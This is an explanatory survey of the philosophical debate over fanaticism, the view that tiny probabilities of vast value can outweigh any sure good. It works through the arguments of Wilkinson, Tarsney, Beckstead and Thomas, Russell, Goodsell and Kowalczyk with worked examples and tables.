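# Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism: should tiny probabilities of vast value decide what we do?

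## What the two views say, and the case for refusing long shots

Fanaticism, in decision theory and ethics, is the view that any certain good is worth giving up for any nonzero chance, however tiny, of a large enough good. On this view, a larger prize can always make up for a smaller chance. Anti-fanaticism is the view that some trades of this kind are irrational, however large the prize. An early example of fanatical reasoning is Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slim chance of eternity in heaven outweighs anything on earth. Philosophers have recently returned to the dispute, largely because some arguments for giving priority to the far future multiply an enormous value by a very small probability.

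Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, opens with a case called Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed the idea behind it. You have $2,000 to give to charity. One charity would spend it on bednets and, you are certain, prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium could run the operations of human minds living blissful lives, and could do so forever. Suppose the probability that your $2,000 makes the difference, and that infinitely many blissful lives follow, is 1 in 10^100, where 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

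Comparing the two donations takes a little vocabulary. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Count one life as one unit of value and, to keep infinity out of it for now, let success bring V blissful lives. Then:

- Bednets: 1 × 1 = 1
- Research: V × 1/10^100 + 0 × (1 − 1/10^100) = V/10^100

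The research has the higher expected value once V exceeds 10^100. Even if the $2,000 would save a billion people from malaria, the research would still have the higher expected value once V exceeded 10^109. So under expected value theory, which ranks prospects by their expected value, you should fund the positronium research, even though you will almost certainly let people die and achieve nothing by it.

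### Fanaticism, anti-fanaticism and the gap between them

Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for sure. The size of the prize V can depend on ε and v, so no single finite prize has to beat every sure good at every probability.

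Expected value theory leads to fanaticism wherever value has no upper limit, but a fanatic need not accept expected value theory. A cautious fanatic may require a prize a million times larger than the arithmetic above does, as long as some prize would be enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same view "recklessness". Russell, in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, adds the claim that a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse than any given bad outcome.

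*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) states anti-fanaticism most sharply. The simple version concerns a choice between a sure good and a gamble with two outcomes. On this version, rationality requires that, for some good outcome, some worse outcome and some probability p above zero, you prefer the good outcome for certain to any gamble that offers a prize with probability p or less and the worse outcome otherwise, however good the prize is.

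Anti-fanaticism is a stronger claim than the denial of fanaticism. Someone who denies fanaticism holds only that, for some sure good and some probability, no prize is bound to make the gamble preferable. A person can accept this and have no settled preference between the sure good and the gamble. They can also think that rationality permits either preference, so that a fanatic and a cautious person can both be perfectly rational. Tarsney calls this middle ground, on which rationality requires neither kind of preference, permissivism. An argument against fanaticism might therefore establish only permissivism.

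The two writers' definitions also differ in that Wilkinson's concerns which prospect is better, while Tarsney's concerns what rationality requires of a person's preferences. Someone could think the positronium research is the better prospect and still doubt that anyone is irrational for buying bednets. Most of the arguments below can be put in either form, and the difference matters only when someone argues that you must choose a prospect because it is better.

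There are two well-known ways to refuse long shots on principle. The first, bounded utility, ranks prospects by expected utility instead of expected value, on a utility scale with a ceiling and a floor, so further gains to an already excellent outcome count for less and less. If saving one life has utility 1 and the ceiling is a million, a chance below one in a million can never beat saving that life for certain, however large the prize.

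Small-probability discounting is a blunter method, in which you ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in a letter of 1714, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The philosopher Bradley Monton named it Nicolausian discounting after him.

### Intuition, tolerance and mortality

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems absurd to them. Tarsney gives two cases that illustrate this. In one, you choose between a guaranteed hundred years of everything that makes a human life good and a gamble that gives you a 1 in 10^100 chance of an even better life and otherwise kills you instantly. In the other, the guaranteed option is hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice for all sentient life on Earth, and losing the gamble means collective annihilation. It is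 hard to imagine a prize that would make either gamble sensible. Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) makes the same point humorously. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that it outweighs Pascal's near-total disbelief.

Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are very unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People in a third study would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. If we habitually round 1 percent down to zero, our reluctance to act on a chance of 1 in 10^100 may be the same mistake. We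 also misjudge large payoffs, as Beckstead and Thomas observe, and in a case like the mugger's we may be reacting to the likelihood of a trick.

This weakens the argument from intuition, but I doubt that it disposes of it.

The experiments show that people ignore risks that plainly matter, which does not establish that every risk matters. Tarsney's cases remain compelling even to readers who have multiplied the numbers.

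The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore tiny probabilities, without relying on intuitions about cases. Every decision theory lets you ignore outcomes with probability zero. But deciding is a practical activity, and people with limited time cannot work out probabilities to arbitrary precision. So any norm for decisions must allow a small margin of error, including the norm about probability zero. If that margin is ε, you may ignore outcomes with probability below ε.

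Whether tolerance rules out fanaticism depends on whether ε is the same for every prospect. Smith appears to favour letting it vary, so that in a prospect with finitely many outcomes it is smaller than the probability of the least likely outcome. This version doesn't rule out fanaticism. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon held that one threshold applies to all prospects, which does rule it out. Wilkinson objects to Buffon's version by applying tolerance to itself. Permission to ignore probabilities below ε is itself a norm and needs its own margin, so you may also ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on up to 1, until you may ignore everything. Similarly, if you may choose a prospect with a 0.1 chance of success, tolerance lets you choose one with the same prize and a chance of 0.1 − ε, then 0.1 − 2ε, although nothing has improved to compensate.

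A defender of Smith could say that the margin applies only once, and not to its own results, but would need to explain why. Even a successful defence would show only that we may ignore small probabilities, which is permissivism, whereas anti-fanatics want to prohibit letting such probabilities decide what we do.

Monton's argument starts from a familiar defence of expected value. If you face the same choice over and over, with independent results, your average winnings will almost certainly approach the expected value of what you choose, so maximising expected value is a good policy in the long run. Monton objects that each of us lives only once, and too briefly to reach the long run. Someone who took a 1 in 10^100 gamble every second for eighty years would make about 2.5 billion attempts and would still have roughly a 1 in 4 × 10^90 chance of ever winning.

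Wilkinson grants that this has force when you are choosing for your own sake. Morality is different, Wilkinson argues, because how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, even the fanatical choices turn out well eventually. But ten billion people gambling every second of their lives would still fall some eighty orders of magnitude short of the attempts needed, which is presumably why Wilkinson adds that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers. Another difficulty is that the gambles are not independent, because whether the universe has the right structure for positronium minds is a single fact. If it does not, every donor to the research loses, however many there are. Wilkinson claims only that the argument leaves fanaticism a live possibility in ethics, not that it decisively answers Monton.

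### A gamble better than all its outcomes

Beckstead and Thomas have a more formal objection, which begins with the St Petersburg gamble, also invented by Nicolaus Bernoulli. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. You receive 2 units of value if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and 2^n if it takes n. The expected value is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ..., or 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. Judged by expected value, the gamble is therefore better than any finite payoff, even though every payoff it can deliver is finite.

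One might blame expected value theory for this. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism is enough to produce the trouble. Their generalised gamble takes shape like this:

1. Start with any payoff x0.
2. By fanaticism, some payoff x1 is large enough that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x0 for sure.
3. Again by fanaticism, some payoff x2 is large enough that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x1 for sure.
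4. Carry on, choosing each xn so that a 1/2^n chance of it is better than the payoff before it.
5. Let the gamble G give a 1/2^n chance of xn, for every n from 1 upwards.

For a fanatic who goes by expected value and starts from one life saved, the opening terms might be these:

| n | Chance | Payoff (lives) | Expected value of that chance alone | Sure payoff it beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
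| 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 13.125 | 13 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1,681 | about 105.06 | 105 |

G is better than saving 13 lives for certain, because its 1/8 chance of saving 105 is better on its own, and G's other outcomes can only add to that. The same reasoning works for every row, so G is better than every payoff it could yield.

The comparison relies on what Beckstead and Thomas call outcome-outcome dominance, the principle that A is at least as good as B if A would turn out at least as well as B no matter what. Their other principle, prospect-outcome dominance, is that A is strictly better than B if A is strictly better than every possible outcome of B. G is strictly better than every possible outcome of G, so by this second principle G is strictly better than itself, which is impossible. A fanatic who accepts that betterness is transitive has to give up one of the two principles.

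Prospect-outcome dominance is more likely to be the principle we have to give up, and giving it up has strange results. Suppose you and a friend hold tickets for two such gambles, each run on a separate coin. Whatever your friend wins, your friend would gladly swap the winnings for your unplayed ticket, even though your ticket is no better than your friend's was before it was played. The main theories that require refusing long shots, including bounded utility, avoid this problem. But they have to be what Beckstead and Thomas call timid, which means they sometimes require refusing a slightly lower probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes.

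A fanatic might reply that nobody will ever offer such a gamble. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey said in 1965 that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying about the size of their bank. Goodsell (2023), in the dissertation *Unbounded Utility*, answers that payment need not be guaranteed. Even if the chance that the bank pays shrinks towards zero as the sum grows, the expected value is still undefined as long as the chance shrinks slowly enough. Whether real actions are like this depends partly on physics, and it would be rash to base a theory of choice on the answer.

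### The pull of infinite payoffs

Fanaticism as defined so far concerns finite prizes, and whether a fanatic prefers a particular finite prize to a sure good still depends on the odds. But fanaticism also implies that any chance of an infinite payoff, however slight, is better than any finite good, which Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Take any finite good x and any probability p above zero. By fanaticism, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for sure. An infinite payoff is better than y, so an infinite payoff with probability p is at least as good as y with probability p, and therefore better than x.

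The result gets stronger if we also assume that A is better than B whenever A is at least as good if some proposition is true and better if it is false. A fanatic must then prefer any increase, however small, in the probability of an infinite payoff to any finite benefit. A similar argument shows that a fanatic will give up any finite good for any chance of playing a generalised St Petersburg gamble, even though all the gamble's payoffs are finite.

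This might change what we do less than it seems to. Perhaps the best way to reach an infinite payoff, if one is possible, is to help civilisation survive and flourish, which is worth doing anyway. But our reasons would change. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking would be that you might live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

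Beckstead and Thomas also describe a future in which the overlap ends. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and correctly believe, with great confidence but not certainty, that no infinite payoff is possible. They must divide vast resources between building an extremely good but finite utopia and researching ways to achieve an infinite payoff. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research. They grow more confident with each failure that the research is hopeless, but they continue because only complete certainty would stop them. This case is more telling than the mugger's because it involves no trickster and the people in it may weigh their evidence without error.

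### Russell and Isaacs, and Goodsell's reply

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, extend the St Petersburg problem by asking how the gamble affects someone who acts on such preferences. Their character Lin values money in proportion to its amount and holds a St Petersburg ticket that pays in dollars. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it is sure to pay a finite sum, so anything worth more than every finite sum would be better than the ticket, and no price, in money or anything else, is the right one.

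Then a stranger across town offers to swap tickets and add $100. The ride costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket turned out to be worth $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she refuses the swap and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had been worth. Lin has followed her preferences at each step and ended up $50 poorer than if she had stayed at home.

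Russell and Isaacs trace the loss to a violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if the possibilities are divided into a finite or endless list of separate cases, an option that is at least as good as another in every case, and better in some, is better overall. The version for finite lists is central to orthodox decision theory. Its best defences are that people who violate it choose strategies that are sure to do worse, pay to avoid information, and reject the advice of better-informed friends who share their goals. Russell and Isaacs argue that these defences work just as well for endless lists.

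Anyone who accepts the principle must also accept a limit on preferences called Limitedness, which rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. Fanaticism generates such a sequence. Limitedness does not require bounded utility, since it allows one prize to be infinitely better than another as long as such steps upward come to an end. Someone who would trade any finite good for the slightest chance of heaven can satisfy Limitedness, so it does not rule out infinity obsession.

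Russell and Isaacs consider a Methuselah who would prefer any nonzero chance of extra years of life to a dollar, however small the chance, if the number of years were large enough. He sounds quite reasonable, but his preference violates the principle, and they write that they're "not sure what to think."

Goodsell is surer, and sides with Methuselah. The case for unbounded utility starts by supposing the opposite, that the value of additional happy lives has a ceiling, and that n happy lives come very close to it. Now consider two fifty-fifty gambles:

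- Chocolate: either a world with one happy person who gets an extra chocolate bar, or a world where 100n people are born and all but n die painlessly as babies.
- No Chocolate: either the world with one happy person and no extra bar, or the world where all 100n people live happily.

If n is large enough, the ceiling makes Chocolate the better gamble, because the other 99n lives add less utility than the chocolate bar. Goodsell, who takes the argument from Vann McGee, finds this ridiculous. The argument involves no tiny probabilities, so the experiments on jurors and insurance give no reason to distrust that reaction.

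Goodsell responds to Lin's case by rejecting the Countable Sure Thing Principle, and offers a proof that unbounded utility leaves little choice. Take two St Petersburg gambles on one series of tosses, which this time pay according to how long the coin takes to land tails. One gamble counts from the first toss and the other from the second. They offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. But suppose you learn that, after the first toss, it took n more tosses to get tails. The gamble that ignores the first toss pays 2^n. The gamble that counts it pays either 2 or 2^(n+1), with equal chances, for an average of 2^n + 1. It is better by one unit whatever n is, so the Countable Sure Thing Principle implies that it is better overall, which contradicts the conclusion that the two gambles are equally good.

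Goodsell's dissertation sets out a theory that keeps the sure-thing principle only for finite lists. The theory also keeps stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. It ranks every pair of prospects, and Goodsell proves that it is consistent with unbounded utility. The proof answers the worry that the fanatic's position is incoherent. A journal version followed as *Decision theory unbound* (2024). Lin still loses her $50 under this theory, and Goodsell accepts that choosing a St Petersburg gamble means certain disappointment.

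Later work concerns how to rank prospects whose expected utility is undefined. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, proposes that the ranking should stay the same if you add a fixed amount to every outcome's utility or multiply every utility by the same positive number, and should reverse if you turn every gain into an equal loss. These principles hold wherever expected utilities exist, and Goodsell shows that they can also hold consistently when expected utilities are undefined. The problem may arise in ordinary choices too. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, considers how to compare real options if their total value has no defined expectation, and uses the difficulty to give a new argument for sensitivity to risk.

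None of this removes the obsessions that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Goodsell mostly sets infinite utilities aside as a simplifying assumption, so the theory doesn't cover the descendants who spend their resources on hopeless research. Even with finite payoffs, someone who follows the theory must still prefer any chance of a St Petersburg gamble, however small, to any fixed good.

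## Arguments that refusing long shots costs more than taking them

Fanatics have to accept that a gamble can be better than every one of its own outcomes. Several philosophers defend fanaticism anyway, because they think refusing long shots leads to something worse. The simplest version of their case is a story by Beckstead and Thomas in which you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the happy years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

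Every trade looked excellent, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. The same problem arises with other numbers. Suppose that for any chance of a payoff, a slightly smaller chance of some larger payoff is better. Then you can start from any sure good and lower the probability in small steps to any positive level, however tiny, raising the payoff enough each time to make the new prospect better than the one before. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than the sure good, which is what fanaticism means.

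So we have to accept fanaticism, deny transitivity, or hold that at least one of these trades is no improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call the third option timidity. On their exact definition, a view is timid if, however strictly you interpret "slightly", there are two slightly different probabilities and a payoff x such that x with the higher probability is no worse than any finite payoff with the lower one. They concentrate on fanaticism and timidity, and leave the denial of transitivity to others, notably the philosopher Larry Temkin.

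Wilkinson gives an argument with the same structure, starting with one life saved for certain and moving to 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999. It rests on Minimal Trade-Offs, the premise that for some fraction r below 1, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for multiplying the probability of success by r. Wilkinson grants that you can deny this. Perhaps there is a threshold, possibly vague or unknown, below which no prize compensates for the lower probability. That is a little counterintuitive, but maybe less so than fanaticism. The devil's trades therefore leave us with two conflicting intuitions, and the other arguments are attempts to decide between them by working out what timidity commits us to.

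### The price of timidity

A defender of timidity might say that refusing the trade is reasonable because even a slight fall in the probability of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle in which a ticket has a 0.1 chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Suppose the raffle is changed so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. This is surely an improvement. Then suppose it is changed again, so that the 99% save 100,000 lives and the 1% save 998. After a thousand such changes, the ticket has a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and the other 1% of wins save nobody. Someone who thinks this final raffle is no better than the first must deny that every change was an improvement. They must hold that losing one life can outweigh a tenfold increase in the number saved, even though the increase is 99 times more likely than the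 loss.

Timidity also makes choices depend on lives that nobody can affect. In the table below, n and N are numbers of good lives, and each column is a way things might turn out.

| Prospect | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Suppose option B yields n lives with probability p + q, and option C yields N lives with probability p, where p is more than a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n. C then offers vastly more lives at a very slightly lower probability. If timidity is true, then in some case like this C is no better than B.

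Now suppose that the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy and that we can't affect whether they exist. Then A is what happens if we create no lives. B adds n lives with probability q, and C adds N lives with probability p. C adds a trillion times as many lives as B, with over a trillion times the probability, but is still no better than B.

To see how this happens, suppose utility is bounded at 1 and n lives bring the world extremely close to that limit. C adds its lives only when the other galaxy is already full of good lives, so they add almost no utility, whereas B's extra lives come when the other galaxy is empty and raise utility from zero to almost 1. Beckstead and Thomas point out that unaffected lives nearby create much the same problem, so excluding distant lives from our decisions would not remove it.

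Their next example contains no small probabilities at all. Suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the ceiling, and that a fair coin decides your fate:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Under bounded utility, A can be better because the additional happy years can be worth less than avoiding one second of misery, even though the two are equally likely. This is a serious objection to a theory whose main attraction was its treatment of tiny probabilities. Tail discounting, which ignores only the extreme ends of a prospect, gives a sensible answer here, though it has similar problems near its threshold.

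A ceiling on value also doesn't rule out every strange long shot. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was as good as the present, but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already so near the ceiling that benefiting everyone adds almost no value, so the second policy can rank higher.

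If there is also a limit to how bad suffering can be, then additional misery hardly counts near that limit, and you should sometimes accept vastly more misery in exchange for a slightly lower chance of suffering it. A limit on the value of happy years might seem plausible, but a limit on the badness of suffering is much harder to accept.

### Scaling up the stakes

Wilkinson next presents a dilemma for anyone who denies fanaticism. Suppose you think a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Could such a chance be better than saving one life for certain?

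Suppose you think that no prize, however large, makes a one-in-a-million gamble better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. You might still think that a one-in-a-million chance of some prize V is better than saving one life for certain. If every value is multiplied by 1,000, the sure option saves 1,000 lives and the gamble's prize is 1,000V, and you must say that the gamble is no longer better. Your ranking has changed, although the second choice is just a larger copy of the first. This violates what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two prospects by the same positive number doesn't change which is better.

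Or perhaps no prize at a probability of one in a million is better than saving one life for sure, or than any other sure good, however small. Then any series of closely spaced probabilities from one in a million up to 1 must contain two neighbours such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise we could move down the series step by step, as with the devil's trades, and arrive at fanaticism. The neighbours can be as close together as you like, so 10^(10^10) lives at one probability would be no better than a barely noticeable benefit at a very slightly higher probability. Wilkinson adds that such a theory would often be useless in practice, because nobody knows probabilities that precisely.

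Bounded utility leads to the first problem, and a fixed threshold for ignoring small probabilities leads to the second. Wilkinson thinks both are absurd. He assumes totalism, on which the value of a world is the total value of the lives in it, so an extra life always adds the same amount, even though it makes sense for your hundredth apple to matter less than your first.

This defence of Scale Independence is weaker than it looks, because you can be more cautious when more is at stake without thinking that each additional life matters less. You might prefer a 0.9 chance of saving two lives to saving one for certain, but also prefer saving a billion people for certain to a 0.9 chance of saving two billion. Bottomley and Williamson appeal to attitudes of this general kind in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), a reply to Wilkinson in *Ethics*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople,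 they reject fanaticism and show that "stakes-sensitive risk attitudes" let them resist the core premises of Wilkinson's argument. Their earlier paper, *Rational risk-aversion* (2023), argues that expected utility theory prohibits a range of reasonable preferences.

Ordinary aversion to risk is not enough to avoid fanaticism. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person replaces each probability p with a weight r(p), so a chance p of a prize y counts for r(p) × u(y), where u(y) is the prize's utility. Beckstead and Thomas note that if utility has no ceiling, a large enough prize can make up for any positive weight, however small. To avoid fanaticism, a person has to become more cautious as the stakes grow, and this gives them a principled reason to reject Scale Independence.

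### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The Egyptology objection began in population ethics. If we should aim for the highest average welfare, then whether creating a new person is good may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. Wilkinson argues that people who deny fanaticism face a similar objection.

Background Independence is the principle that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome doesn't change which prospect is better. If anti-fanatics reject it, which of two options is better today can depend on how much value there was in ancient Egypt. Even if they accept it, their choices can depend on how uncertain they are about ancient Egypt.

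To see why, suppose one option gives a value of 1 for sure, and another gives a 0.01 chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. The gamble isn't much of a long shot, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the total also includes a background value from everything that has happened elsewhere, which doesn't depend on your choice or on whether the gamble succeeds. Your uncertainty about this background value follows a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 100. This bell-shaped curve has half its probability between −100 and 100 and much heavier tails than a normal curve, so extreme values are fairly likely.

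What is the chance that the total is at least 0? With the sure thing, the background must be at least −1, which has a probability of about 0.503. With the gamble, there is a 0.99 chance that you win nothing and need a background of at least 0, and a 0.01 chance that you win and need only −1,000. That gives 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.968, or about 0.505. The gamble is also ahead at other levels:

| Total of at least | Chance with the sure thing | Chance with the gamble |
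|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.9683 | 0.9684 |
| −100 | 0.7516 | 0.7522 |
| 0 | 0.5032 | 0.5047 |
| 100 | 0.2516 | 0.2571 |
| 1,000 | 0.0318 | 0.0364 |

The gamble is more likely than the sure 1 to reach any given total u. The sure 1 lifts the total to u or above only if the background falls within one unit below u. Winning 1,000 does so if the background falls within 1,000 units below u, but the chance of winning is only 1 in 100. So the gamble is ahead whenever the background is more than 100 times as likely to fall in the 1,000-unit band as in the one-unit band. With this Cauchy distribution, it is always at least about 127 times as likely. With a normal distribution of similar spread, the probability falls so fast on the left that the sure 1 would be better at avoiding very low totals.

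Stochastic dominance therefore favours the gamble. (Wilkinson's paper mistakenly names the safe option as the winner in one sentence.) The method, which Wilkinson takes from Tarsney, works for any probability ε and sure value v if the prize is large enough and the scale of the background is at least v/ε. For a chance of one in a billion, the scale must be at least a billion times the sure value. The method leaves open whether our real uncertainty is that wide.

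Someone who denies fanaticism must therefore refuse some gamble if they know what happened in ancient Egypt, but accept the same gamble if they are uncertain enough about what happened there. Wilkinson admits that this is less damaging than the original objection, because we may know enough about Egypt to rule out such wide uncertainty, but still finds it absurd that beliefs about Egypt should matter at all.

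The Indology argument makes the same result look worse. Suppose you are uncertain about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less about, and that years of research would tell you exactly how much value it contained. Whatever the answer, you would then be adding a known amount to both options, so by Background Independence you would conclude that the gamble is no better than the sure thing. But before you do the research, stochastic dominance requires you to judge the gamble better, even though you already know that you would conclude otherwise if you learned more.

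### Russell's objection

Russell argues that the principles that make these arguments attractive count against fanaticism. The argument about distant galaxies seems to rely on Separability, the principle that one prospect is better than another if and only if it is still better when you add the same distant prospect to both. Russell shows that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

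Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2 happy lives if a coin lands heads on the first toss, 4 if it first does so on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Two other gambles, X and Y, also depend on a separate coin. If that coin lands heads, X creates one happy life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
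|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The columns give the result of the bonus coin and the toss on which the main coin first lands heads. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8, so it stochastically dominates both. Separability then implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. But the last row is twice W in every column, so the two combinations always create the same number of lives.

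We can restrict Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes. This version is consistent with stochastic dominance and supports fanaticism. For example, suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a 0.01 chance of saving 101. Suppose also that a distant galaxy contains nobody if the gamble would succeed, and otherwise contains between 1 and 100 people, with each number equally likely. If we count everyone, the sure option gives a 0.01 chance of 1 life and a 0.0099 chance of each number from 2 to 101. The gamble gives a 0.01 chance of 101 and a 0.0099 chance of each number from 1 to 100, so it is better by stochastic dominance. The restricted principle lets us ignore the distant people, so the gamble is also better without them. The same construction works for any probability.

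It is hard to find a reason for accepting the restricted principle that isn't equally a reason for accepting the general one. If what happens far away is irrelevant when there are finitely many possibilities, it is unclear why it should become relevant when there are infinitely many. Russell leaves this open. Another way out, which entails that fanaticism is false, is to keep full Separability and deny that enough extra value far away can always make up for a loss nearby. For instance, the value of each galaxy might have its own upper limit.

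Russell makes a similar objection to the Indology argument, which relies on the principle that if one prospect is not better than another given any possible answer to some question, it is not better now. Russell calls this Negative Reflection. A fanatic can't accept both this and stochastic dominance. In the earlier example, you and a friend hold tickets for separate generalised St Petersburg gambles. If your friend's payoffs are made slightly higher, your friend's ticket stochastically dominates yours, so it is better. Yet your unplayed ticket is better than any payoff your friend's ticket could turn out to give, so Negative Reflection implies that your friend's ticket is not better.

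Negative Reflection is also doubtful if some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose that neither a wilderness hike nor a night at the theatre is better than the other, and that adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't change this. One prospect gives you the hike with a sticker if a fair coin lands heads and the theatre if it lands tails. The other gives you the theatre on heads and the plain hike on tails. The first prospect is better by stochastic dominance, but its outcome isn't better than the other's whichever way the coin lands.

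A person who accepts bounded utility can escape the Indology argument's charge of irrationality, because bounded utility satisfies both Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance. But they must either reject Background Independence, in which case what actually happened in ancient Egypt can matter, or deny that value in one place can always compensate for value in another.

A weaker principle also supports fanaticism. The Sure Thing Principle allows the same kind of reasoning as Reflection, but only over finitely many possibilities. Russell proves that, together with Background Independence, stochastic dominance and some assumptions about comparing and compensating for value, it implies fanaticism about either good outcomes or bad ones. To see why, suppose the utility of n happy lives is −2^(−n). This never rises above 0, and adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome leaves all rankings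 unchanged, as Background Independence requires. But if unhappy lives count as negative numbers, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and twenty have a utility of about −1 million. Utility falls without limit as more are added, so this scale avoids fanaticism about happiness but leads to fanaticism about misery.

After Russell's objections, defenders of fanaticism can no longer claim to be just following simple, general principles. They need restricted versions of them, and the restrictions look arbitrary. Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false, however. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of an Egyptology argument can survive Russell's and Goodsell's objections.

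### Rescuing people from two islands

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism* (forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*), instead uses a rescue case. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You can certainly reach the small island, which has one person on it, but you have only a 1/3 chance of reaching the large island, which has four.

Suppose you don't know who is where, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you go to the small island, each has a 1/5 chance of survival. If you try for the large one, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance, which is higher. Trying for the large island is therefore better for each of them, and so plausibly better overall. If you do know who is where, the same numbers of people live and die, and it shouldn't matter which people they are, so trying for the large island is still better.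 In general, with n people on the small island, m on the large one and a chance p of reaching the large one, trying for the large island is better whenever p × m is greater than n, which is true for any p above zero if m is large enough.

Each person on the islands is comparing a lower and a higher chance of the same thing, survival, rather than trading a good for a tiny chance of a larger one. Even someone who would ignore small probabilities in their own life can therefore agree that the higher chance is better. An opponent will probably question the step from each person's chances to what is best overall. If p is one in a billion, going to the large island improves everyone's chances but almost certainly saves no one. Kowalczyk replies that it is implausible to ignore, on behalf of the group, a possibility that no member could reasonably ignore. That is a better reply than an appeal to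 expected value, though it won't persuade someone who cares mainly about how many people actually survive.

Kowalczyk also explains why we might reasonably hesitate over particular long shots even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert says that your donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number saved is 1.25, which is more than the one life you could instead save for certain. But if the expert's estimate could be wrong by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and you can't tell whether donating is better.

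The argument has its own problem with infinity. If an endless row of people is in danger, two rescue plans can save the same numbers with the same probabilities even though the first gives every person a better chance. The first plan then seems both better than the second and equally good. Kowalczyk admits that the original principles are therefore inconsistent and need restricting. Russell made the same complaint about the other arguments.

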